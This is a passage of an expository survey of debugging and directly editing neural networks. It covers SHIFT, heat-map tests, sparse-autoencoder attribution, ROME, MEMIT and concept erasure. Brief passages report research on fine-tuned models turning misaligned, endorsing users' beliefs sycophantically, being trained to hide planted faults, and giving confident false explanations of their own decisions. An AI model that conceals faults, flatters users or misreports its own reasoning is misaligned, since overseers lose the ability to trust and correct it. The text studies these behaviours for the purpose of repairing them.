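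In SHIFT, a person supplies the missing specification by judging that gender should not count. Marks and colleagues say that the person need not know the unwanted cue in advance. Their experiment is not a strict test of this, because the researchers who judged the features had planted the fault themselves. The model was also tiny by current standards, and the task had only two possible answers. The method needs a sparse autoencoder for the model, and the autoencoders in the experiment missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, so a person could not inspect a cue hidden in that part. SHIFT nevertheless remains a standard illustration of targeted repair, for example in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026).

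### Whether explanations help people find faults

SHIFT relied on experts. Researchers had been asking for years whether non-experts could debug a learned program if given an explanation of it. In 2010, in *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues considered what they called "machine-learned programs", which learn from one person's data, as spam filters do. They noted that these programs have no source code to read and argued that only the user can judge whether one is correct. For example, one person may want a newsletter that another considers junk.

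Their first study involved nine students with no experience of machine learning. The students corrected labels that they believed a computer had assigned to passages from a transcript. At first, almost all thought the computer looked for single keywords. After seeing explanations, seven thought the relationships between passages mattered, and five thought the computer used combinations of words. Five realised that it used probabilities, though they still expected it to follow fixed rules.

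In fact, a researcher had labelled the transcripts by hand and then changed 30% of the labels at random. The explanations therefore did not describe how the labels were produced, yet the students revised their beliefs to fit the explanations. The study is good evidence that explanations change what people believe about a program, but it cannot show that the new beliefs are more accurate.

Kulesza and colleagues then built AutoCoder, a prototype with a real learning algorithm. It displayed the words that most influenced each label, and the user could delete or add rules. It also showed how many passages each rule might affect and updated the labels immediately. Users could therefore observe the program, repair it and partly check the repair, though the program was simple enough to describe as a list of influential words.

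Ten years later, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test of heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. They sorted bugs into those that arise in the training data, in the model's weights, or in the inputs after training, then planted examples of each and checked whether the heat maps revealed them.

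For one planted bug, the researchers added an unwanted cue to the training data by placing every bird in front of the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals. Most of the 15 heat-map methods correctly highlighted the background. On a strict measure of similarity to a map of the background alone, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. On a looser measure, all 15 scored at least 0.78.

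The other bugs were harder to spot. When the researchers mislabeled 10% of the training pictures, the heat maps for those pictures looked much the same as those from a classifier trained on the correct labels. As in earlier tests, some maps barely changed when the researchers replaced the upper layers' weights with random ones. Heat maps for unfamiliar kinds of pictures could also look normal.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. They saw the pictures, the classifier's answers and the heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound classifier and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background, depending on the type of heat map. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended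 the classifier anyway. They rejected classifiers with the other bugs more firmly, mainly because the answers were wrong.

The participants could judge the answers because they could recognise dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely more on explanations in a field they know nothing about. The following year, *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) still said the usefulness of explanations for debugging was hard to measure, and proposed a shared collection of deliberately faulty models. The auditing benchmarks of 2026 provide something similar for language models.

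### Tracing a language model's bad answers

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong health advice, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found a feature connected with the problem, which it called a "misaligned persona". OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes several other features, related to helpful assistants, that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and links them causally to good behaviour.

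These studies compared a model before and after fine-tuning. But the features that change most do not necessarily cause the fault, and an engineer may not have a sound earlier version for comparison. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a method that needs only the faulty model. They collected prompts to which the model sometimes gave a good answer and sometimes a bad one, then looked for the features that made the bad answer more likely than the good one.

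Their autoencoder had two million features, so they estimated the effects from slopes, as in SHIFT. For one feature at one token of the prompt, the estimate is

δ = −(**g** · **d**)((**a** − **ā**) · **d**)

Here **a** is the list of activations, **ā** is its average over many prompts, and **d** is the activation direction that represents the feature. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and **g** measures how the loss would change if each activation rose slightly. A positive δ means that returning the feature to its average level would make the answer less likely.

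Suppose the feature's value is 3, its average is 1, and the loss for a bad answer falls by 0.2 for each unit the feature rises. Then δ = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so returning the feature to its average would multiply the bad answer's probability by about e^−0.4, or 0.67. If the loss for a good answer rises by 0.05 per unit, its δ is −0.1. The difference, 0.5, is the feature's score for this token. The researchers averaged these scores over all tokens and answer pairs.

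The researchers tried the method on a model with emergent misalignment, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs. They then tested the 100 highest-scoring features for each. Weakening some of these features reduced the bad behaviour in the faulty model, and strengthening some produced it in a sound one. More of them passed these tests than did the 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models.

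Of the features tested, the same one had the largest effect in both cases. Strengthening it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. It was associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature. The two behaviours seem to share a cause, which would have been hard to guess from the answers alone.

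This is closer to a diagnosis than most work on large models, but it is not yet a complete repair. The texts that activated the feature most were ordinary political arguments, so switching it off permanently might also worsen the model's response to a legitimate request for a fiery speech. The post gives no scores for the model's other abilities. The evaluation also relied on a language model, GPT-5, to grade the answers and describe what the feature represented.

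### Repair by further training

Most engineers would try fine-tuning before looking for features. Fine-tuning does not require finding the cause of a fault, and it can take very little data. In research on emergent misalignment, a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. When good examples are easy to collect and the fault is easy to recognise, an engineer may have no reason to examine the network's internals.

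In the SHIFT experiment, training on balanced biographies gave 93.0% accuracy on professions and 91.9% for the worst group, while SHIFT with further training gave 93.1% and 89.0%. Ordinary training was therefore at least as good when balanced labels were available, and it spared people the work of interpreting 67 features. Without balanced labels, ordinary training could not have fixed the fault, because gender predicted every label in the training data just as well as profession did.

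Balanced examples are not always available. Marks and colleagues mention tasks in which examples of different classes come from different sources, so a classifier can learn to recognise the source instead of the class. The problem is more worrying for language models that learn from human approval. If people approve of every answer that seems good to them, the training data cannot be used to distinguish being right from seeming right to the person judging, even if more data of the same kind is added.

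Fine-tuning also makes the repair harder to check. It can change every weight, and a better test score does not show whether the fault is gone or only less visible. In the auditing games, researchers trained models to conceal their planted faults, so concealment is possible. An engineer who instead switches off 55 known features, or calculates changes to a few chosen weights, has a record of what changed. The record does not prove that the repair is safe, but the engineer can use it to decide where to look if something else goes wrong.

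The two approaches also work well together. In SHIFT, switching off features provided most of the improvement, and further training recovered some of the accuracy lost in that crude removal.

### Where the definition comes under strain

People may agree that a network is faulty but not on what it should do instead. If a diffusion model draws only men as doctors, some people might want half of the doctors to be women, while others might want the share to match the profession today in whichever country the user has in mind. An engineer can trace why the model draws only men without settling this, but cannot say when the repair is finished. The same problem arises when people disagree about when a model should endorse a user's beliefs. A network can therefore be debugged only against a stated requirement, and its users may not agree on one.

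A cause spread over many components is a more technical problem. Suppose either of two units is enough to produce a blemish. Switching off one leaves the blemish in place, so an engineer who tests units one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The slope estimates used for language models can be wrong in a similar way, because they score each feature as if the others stayed the same.

How widely a cause seems to be spread also depends on the parts people use to describe it. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues looked at how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 parts, counting both features and the autoencoders' leftover errors, accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison somewhat favors features, since each leftover error counts as one part but can carry a great deal of information.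 Still, a cause that looks too scattered to work with in terms of neurons may be manageable in terms of features. The definition of debuggability requires only that people can find and change a cause, even a large one, and whether they can may depend on which tools exist at the time.

When a fault comes from the training data, the bug could be located in the data or in the network. A classifier that associates birds with the sky, for example, has learned a pattern that was in its examples. Programmers normally fix source code rather than the machine code compiled from it, and by the same reasoning an engineer should fix the data and retrain. Repairing only the network leaves the fault in the data for the next network. But retraining a large model is expensive, and many people who use one have never seen its data.

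It is also hard to trace a fault back to particular training examples. Heat maps did not reveal the wrong labels in the 2020 tests, though Adebayo and colleagues found early signs that ranking training examples by their influence on an answer might work better. Sometimes no single example is wrong. In the SHIFT experiment, every biography had the right label, and the fault came from which biographies were selected. A full diagnosis may therefore need to identify both the features that produce the behaviour and the training data that led to them.

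### Readable code that no person wrote

Language models now write ordinary source code. This tests Bau's argument about algorithms, in which a program proves that its author understood the problem. If a language model writes a payroll program and nobody reads it, the program, like a learned one, does not prove that any person understands payroll.

It is still far easier to debug than a network. The code has lines and named variables and functions, and a programmer can stop it anywhere with an ordinary debugger. The fix may be a change to one line. A network is therefore hard to debug more because it is a mass of unnamed numbers than because no human wrote it.

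The lack of an author still matters at the first step, because the request that produced the code may have been vague and no programmer can explain what a strange line was for. A language model can offer a reason if asked, but *Pando* showed that models can learn to give false explanations of their own decisions with confidence. Names and comments can also mislead. Models can write code faster than people can read it, so no one may have time to debug a very large program, even if it is debuggable in principle.

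People can also extract readable code from a trained network. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents a method called MIPS, which starts with a small recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and keeps an internal state. MIPS converts the network into a finite state machine, which is a list of possible states and the rules for moving between them. It then looks for a short formula that reproduces the rules and writes the result as Python code. MIPS solved 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved 30 of the 62 by writing code directly, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved.

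For those 32 tasks, the learned program became ordinary code that a programmer could check line by line. The lamp network would be a natural candidate for the same conversion, since its whole computation fits in the rule "exactly one switch is up". A network that writes essays or draws bedrooms may have no such short equivalent, and engineers who want to repair such a network have to work with its activations and weights.

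## Editing a network by changing its weights directly

Switching off units can remove something from a network's output, but it cannot give a language model new information, such as the name of a company's new chief executive. Fine-tuning can do this by adjusting the weights in many small steps, using training examples. Direct model editing instead calculates the new weights from a formula, usually for one layer or a few, and leaves the other layers unchanged. The best-known formulas treat a layer as a memory, an idea that Bau's group applied first to image generators and then to language models.

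### A layer as an associative memory

An associative memory stores pairs of keys and values, and returns the value that goes with a given key. In 1972, Kohonen and Anderson each described how a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, can serve as one. The keys and values are lists of numbers, and multiplying the matrix W by a key k gives the value v:

v = Wk

If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the matrix W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … stores every pair perfectly. (The product vkᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k.) Multiplying W by k₂ gives v₂, because all the other terms become zero. A matrix with N columns can store at most N such keys. To store more, Kohonen accepted some error and chose the W with the smallest total squared error over all the pairs.

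Any layer that multiplies its input by weights has the same form as this kind of memory, though nobody trains a modern network to be one. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, used this fact to edit StyleGAN2, a GAN. In a typical layer, the key is a list of 512 numbers computed at one position in the picture, and the value is a list of 2,304 numbers that draws a small patch around that position. The same key matched similar places in many pictures. A rule such as "draw a spire on top of a tower" is then a single key-value pair, and changing its value changes every tower the generator draws. The researchers made trees grow out of church towers and removed watermarks.

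A user could make such a change without writing any code. To put hats on horses, for example, the user copied a rider's helmet from one picture, pasted it onto a horse's head in another, and marked a few more horses' heads to show where the rule should apply. The program then changed the weights in about eight seconds, and the generator drew hats on many types of horses in many poses.

Bau and colleagues changed only one layer of the generator, and only along a direction that depended on the key. They limited the change because adjusting all the weights to reproduce the user's examples did not give a general rule. With so many weights to adjust, the generator could match the examples and little else. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) extended the single-layer method to image classifiers.

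### Tracing a fact through a language model

An engineer can see a spire in a picture and mark it, but a fact in a language model has no visible location. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for one with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and ran it three times:

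1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers record all its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but copy in the clean activations at one token and one layer. The remaining layers then run as usual.

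The rise in probability from the second run to the third measures how much those activations matter. If the noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one state raises it to 0.5, that state's effect is 0.4. The researchers repeated the third run for every token and layer to map the effect of each state.

They averaged the maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations just before the answer helped a great deal, as expected, since the answer has to be there by then. Restoring them much earlier, at the last token of the subject's name, also had a strong effect. Restoring the state after layer 15 at that token recovered 8.7 points.

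At this early site, the MLPs contributed at most 6.6 points and the attention heads at most 1.6. In a further test, the researchers restored a state but kept the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they had been acting through the MLPs above them.

Meng and colleagues concluded that an MLP in the middle layers takes in a representation of the subject and produces facts about it, which attention heads later copy to the end of the sentence. The last token of the subject's name is a plausible place for this, because the model processes text from left to right and doesn't have the whole name until then. An MLP contains two matrices. On this account, the first matrix, followed by a nonlinear step, produces a key, and the second matrix turns the key into a value.

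### Deriving the edit

To change the fact, the researchers used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which gives the second matrix a new key-value pair, k\* and v\*. The key k\* represents the subject, and the value v\* makes the model name the new object, such as Paris instead of Seattle.

Let the columns of K be the old keys and the columns of V their values, and suppose that W already minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². The new matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error while satisfying Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. If Ŵ = W + Δ, the change adds exactly ‖ΔK‖² to the error, because W was already the best fit. This increase, the damage, is the sum of the squared changes in the layer's outputs for the old keys.

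With C = KKᵀ, the slope of the damage with respect to Δ is 2ΔC. At the minimum, no change that respects the constraint can lower the damage any further. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, turns this into the condition ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, where Λ is a list of numbers still to be found. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Inserting this into Ŵk\* = v\* gives

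Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the value the engineer wants minus the value the layer gives now. The change is called "rank one" because every row of it is a multiple of the same list, C⁻¹k\*.

A 2×2 matrix is enough to try this out. Let W be the identity, which returns every key unchanged, and let the old keys be four copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1). The new key (1, 1) should give (1, 3). Then C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), and (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* is 1.25. Before the edit, the layer gives (1, 1) for the new key, so the difference is (0, 2) and Λ is (0, 1.6). The edited matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6).

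| Key | Copies | Output before | Output after the edit | Output if the edit ignores C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | New | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |

Any successful edit has to add two numbers to the second row that sum to 2. Changing the first number affects four stored keys and changing the second affects only one, so putting most of the change in the second does less damage. Adding 0.4 to the first and 1.6 to the second gives a damage of 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2. An edit computed without C would add 1 to each, for a damage of 4 × 1² + 1² = 5.

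The edit therefore disturbs the common key less by disturbing the rare one more. In a language model, this should protect subjects that come up often more than obscure ones. Meng and colleagues could not list all the keys GPT-2 XL had learned, so they estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text, and the subjects protected most are those that come up often in that sample. The formula doesn't depend on the assumption that W is a best fit to some list of pairs, which training never gave the layer. An engineer who wants to change the old outputs as little as possible arrives at the same formula.

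To get k\*, the researchers put each of 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averaged the keys at the name's last token. They found v\* by gradient descent, looking for the output that made the new object most probable. A penalty kept the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the originals, so that changing the tower's location to Paris would not also change the model's description of what the tower is.

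### ROME's results

An edit should pass at least three tests. Efficacy means that the model gives the new answer when prompted with the wording used for the edit. Generalisation means that it also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded. Specificity means that its answers about other subjects stay the same.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to measure all three. An edit passed the first two tests if the new answer became more probable than the old one. For specificity, they asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was true, and checked that the old answer was still more probable than the new one. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements, as percentages.

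| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a trained network that calculates the change | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method except ROME did badly on generalisation or specificity. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, a model edited with MEND also placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in medicine. The model edited with ROME did not change Millikan's field, and it generated text in which Curie invented the first vaccine, which was consistent with the edit even though the edit did not mention vaccines. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from ROME with texts from the more limited kind of fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely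 to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

These were striking results in 2022, but the tests were lenient. A model could pass the efficacy test by making the new answer more probable than the old one, even if it never wrote the new answer. The researchers presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and said it was not meant for large-scale use. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later applied ROME to a language model that is not a transformer.

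### Editing many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts many at once and spreads the change over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that it handled about a hundred times as many edits as other methods could. In the form given in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), the change to one layer is

Δ = RNᵀ(C + NNᵀ)⁻¹

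The columns of N are the new keys, and those of R are the differences between the desired values and the current ones. MEMIT minimizes the total error over old and new pairs together, so unlike ROME, it does not have to produce the new values exactly. In the two-by-two example, this formula would raise the second output for the new key from 1 to 2.11 instead of 3, but the damage to the old keys would be 0.99 instead of 3.2.

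*AlphaEdit* (2024) instead restricts the change to the null space of the old keys, which is the set of directions that none of them uses. Such a change leaves the old outputs unchanged. The two-by-two example has no such direction, because its old keys point along both axes. If all the old keys were (1, 0), adding 2 to the last entry of W would give the new key its value without changing any old output. Real keys are thousands of numbers long, and ordinary text may hardly use some directions, so there may be room for many such edits. The guarantee covers only the keys in the engineer's sample, so an edit can still alter a fact that never came up in the sample.

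### Correcting and erasing concepts in image generators

A diffusion model that draws every doctor as a man has learned to associate the word "doctor" with pictures of men. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) changes such associations with a formula closely related to MEMIT's. In a model like Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns each word into a list of numbers. In each cross-attention layer, where the text influences the picture, two matrices each convert this list into another. One of the new lists helps determine which part of the picture the word affects, and the other determines what the word contributes there. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces both matrices.

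The engineer draws up a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve. The new matrix W minimises

Σ_E ‖Wc − v\*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

The first sum penalizes deviation from the new outputs v\*, and the second penalizes changes to the outputs for the preserved concepts. ROME and MEMIT use statistics from general text to determine what to protect, whereas here the engineer specifies the concepts to preserve. As in MEMIT, a formula gives the new weights directly. The calculation takes less than a minute.

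To correct a bias, UCE sets v\* to the old output for "doctor" plus some amount of the output for "female" or "male". The right amount varies by profession, so the program finds it by trial and error. It generates pictures of doctors, uses an image classifier called CLIP to label them as men or women, adjusts the amount and edits again. Once the shares of men and women are within five percentage points of the target, the program adds "doctor" to the list of concepts to preserve, so that later corrections to other professions don't undo this one.

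The algorithm accepts any target ratio, and Gandikota and colleagues chose equal shares of men and women. They measured the remaining bias as the difference between the desired and actual shares, divided by the desired share. For doctors, it fell from 0.78 to 0.20. If women were the minority throughout, their share rose from about 11% to about 40%. Over 35 professions, the average bias fell from 0.67 to 0.22 with UCE and to 0.44 with TIME, an earlier editing method. With the researchers' preservation list added, TIME did better than UCE on analysts, at 0.13 against 0.20.

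Correcting a single word doesn't correct every phrase that contains it. In the researchers' tests, 50% of the pictures of "a person" showed men, compared with 88% of the pictures of "a successful person". The gender labels came from a classifier that can make mistakes and allows for only two genders.

The same formula can erase a concept. To remove an artist's style, the engineer sets the output for the artist's name to the output for "art". Erasing up to 100 artists at once barely affected other pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance rose from the original model's 14.49 to 15.09 after 100 erasures. After 500 it reached 72.40, and the pictures no longer matched their descriptions well. The researchers suggest that the model needs some minimum number of artists to draw anything properly.

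They also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. An image classifier recognised the object in 78.2% of the original model's pictures and in 2.6% of the edited models' pictures. Its accuracy on the other nine kinds rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. An older method based on fine-tuning reduced recognition of the erased object to 12.6%, but also reduced accuracy on the others to 63.2%.

A concept may remain in the model even when its recognition rate is low. UCE changes the effect of the words in a prompt but leaves nearly all the weights in the layers that draw the picture unchanged, so another prompt might still produce the concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), a team that included Bau, distinguish two ways an erasure might work: it may make the model less likely to generate the concept, or it may interfere with the internal guidance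 that steers the model towards it. Their tests included prompts designed to bring the concept back and probes of the model's internals. They found a tension between keeping side effects small and withstanding such prompts.

Testing only concepts distant from the erased one can also miss side effects. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that current erasure methods degrade pictures of concepts nobody meant to remove. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that erases 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds on a single graphics processor, and reports only minimal harm to other concepts.

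### Tests closer to real use

By this time, tests of language-model editing had become so easy that almost every method passed. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions a model had answered wrongly, edited the model to correct its answers one at a time, and asked the questions again under ordinary conditions. Six editing methods succeeded on average in 38.5% of cases with Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while a simple form of fine-tuning did slightly better, at 61.1%.

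The researchers then changed the test one step at a time to see where the difference came from. The table shows ROME's success on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions.

| Test conditions | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5 |
| With a task instruction before the question | 93.0 |
| And the model continues from its own words | 85.1 |
| And a language model judges the whole answer | 78.3 |
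| And the model decides when to stop | 55.6 |

The usual test uses teacher forcing, which means the tester supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while checking each new one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets "Wilhelm" wrong, it still receives "Wilhelm" before it has to produce "Conrad". The test also gives credit for each correct word and cuts the model's answer off at the length of the correct answer.

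The last step lowers performance the most. When the edited models generated text until they stopped on their own, they often repeated the answer over and over or added something false. The seriousness of the repetition is debatable, since the user still gets the right name. False additions are worse, and the usual test could not have detected them.

Real facts also keep changing, so Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to the same model. The average success rate fell to 9.3%, and ROME's was 0.1% on all three models they tried. The simple fine-tuning method reached 40.5%, but on two of the models it left less than a tenth of unrelated answers intact. GRACE, which stores its edits in an external module, preserved every unrelated answer but got only about 2% of the new ones right. MEMIT did best when given all the edits in one batch, but no combination of method and batch size reached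 30%.

### Related facts and accumulating damage

If an edit changes a model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also infer that it is in France and that a visitor from London could reach it by train. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these consequences ripple effects and reports that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worst on questions that combine two facts, and that results generally decline as the number of steps grows. The best method in the 2023 comparison put the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged.

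An edit can fail when the sentence is reversed. MEMIT has to process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately, because the key represents the subject of the sentence and the two sentences have different subjects.

Repeated edits also harm abilities unrelated to the edited facts. According to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the model first gradually loses earlier edits and other abilities, then suddenly breaks down. With MEMIT, the breakdown came after about 1,400 edits, but GPT-2 XL had lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before that. With ROME, a single unlucky edit could disable the model.

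Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometrical explanation. A layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. For each direction, they divide the size of the change an edit causes by the typical size of the activations. A change of 0.1 is 1% of the signal in a direction where activations are typically around 10, but ten times the signal where they are around 0.01. The range in real models is far wider. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the measured strength of the strongest direction is about 100 million times that of the weakest.

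This explains how a small edit can cause a large relative distortion, and the measurements after 1,000 MEMIT edits fit this explanation. It doesn't show that the weak directions carry anything the model needs, and Ren and colleagues don't assume that they do. Their evidence linking distortion to lost ability is correlational. Their more important finding is practical. Weight-editing methods consistently damaged the models' core abilities, and a simple system that looks up the relevant correction and adds it to the prompt did better in every condition they tested.

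Some methods try to combine the advantages of both. *EngramEdit* (2026) describes a method that stores new facts in a conditional memory, a set of learned entries that the model activates when relevant. It reports that the method continued to outperform competing methods through 5,000 successive edits and on questions that combine up to four facts. As with earlier methods, the evidence comes mainly from standard editing benchmarks.

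So there is currently little reason to use ROME or MEMIT instead of a prompt to keep facts up to date. The case for changing weights is stronger when the weights are public and the aim is to stop the model from doing something. Gandikota and colleagues point out that users can easily disable a safety filter that sits outside an image generator. Users could leave out a prompt just as easily, but undoing a change to the weights is harder.

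### Whether a successful edit shows understanding

Meng and colleagues used ROME to test their account of how models recall facts. They tried the edit at every layer and token and found that it worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the location they had identified by causal tracing. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the facts were stored.

The hallway lamp shows why this inference needs care. Its output is A − 2B, where B is the unit that signals that both switches are up. To keep the lamp on in that case, an engineer could change the weight on B from −2 to −1, which makes the output 1. The engineer could also double the weight on A, which makes the output 4 − 2 = 2 and leaves the lamp's behavior unchanged in the other three cases. An engineer who tried only the change to A might wrongly conclude from its success that A had been turning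 the lamp off.

Something similar seems to happen in language models. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, for 652 facts that the language model GPT-J reproduced correctly. Tracing located many of these facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet editing those layers still worked. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

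The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation probably comes from that one layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with other measures of success, including performance on paraphrases, and with another model and dataset. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the model to produce them from a noisy input, as in causal tracing. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

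Their explanation is that the layers of a transformer build up information step by step, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. On this view, causal tracing may correctly identify where the information is without showing where an edit would work.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a more extreme case. An earlier method makes a language model more truthful by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activations best separate true answers from false ones. When Wang and Veitch applied the method to random sets of 16 heads, it worked much less well, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special. But when they used training to find the best change for each set, random sets often did as well as the chosen one,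 and both came close to the results of training that was not restricted to particular heads. Five of 24 heads picked at random achieved similar results when changed alone.

This result covers one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model, and truthfulness may be easier to steer from many places than a fact about the Space Needle. But it shows that using random locations as a control can mislead if the editing method happens to suit the chosen location. Here, unlike the random heads, the chosen heads supplied good statistics for calculating the change.

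An edit may also teach the model a shortcut instead of the intended fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) points out that standard tests contain no negative examples, cases in which the new answer would be wrong. An edit therefore passes even if it merely makes the model say "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up. Tests with negated sentences and fact-checking questions showed that even leading methods often relied on such shortcuts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined how far an inserted fact behaves like one learned in training, for example whether it carries over to related contexts. Edits like ROME's did poorly. Fine-tuning on many documents written to be consistent with the new fact often worked, though not for claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

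Some evidence still supports part of the original account. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, and ROME works better at that token than at others. Editing "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" also leaves the reverse statement unchanged, which fits the idea that the subject acts as a key. A failure that the proposed mechanism predicts is better evidence for it than another successful edit, which a shortcut could have produced.

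## Comparing a trained network with an evolved organism

Meng and colleagues tested their account of factual recall by damaging a model and seeing what stopped working, much as physiologists do with animals. In his thesis, Bau compares computer scientists who study the products of training to biologists who study the products of evolution.

The comparison rests on three premises. First, blind selection produced both systems. Evolution keeps the variants that reproduce and training keeps the changes that reduce an error, both without a plan for how the result should work. Second, no designer can explain the parts. Third, both kinds of system can work well even though nothing in their making favoured a design that people could understand.

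If the premises hold, researchers have to learn by experiment, and Bau modeled his single-unit experiments after work in neuroscience. In 1959, Lettvin and his colleagues recorded from the frog's optic nerve, and later researchers found a neuron in a human brain that responded to the actress Halle Berry. Bau started from the neuron doctrine, the idea that a single neuron can represent a single concept, although he knew that most neuroscientists now think brains spread information over many neurons.

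### How far the premises hold

Training uses more information than evolution does to choose each change. In the lamp network with a weight of −1 where −2 belongs, evolution would try random new values, such as −0.8 and −1.2, and keep whichever worked better. Gradient descent uses the slope of the error to calculate that the weight should go down. This advantage increases with the size of the network. In a network with n weights, a small step in a random direction typically changes the error by about 1/√n as much as a step of the same length straight down the slope, and half of the random steps make the error larger. For a billion weights, 1/√n is about 1/32,000.

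Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, look for evolution in the research field itself. Algorithms vary from paper to paper, new papers inherit traits from old ones, and some traits die out. For example, the max(0, …) step used in the lamp network became common while an older alternative declined. They compare training to development, the process that turns an inherited description into a working body. Turing drew nearly the same parallel in 1950, comparing the structure of the child machine to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

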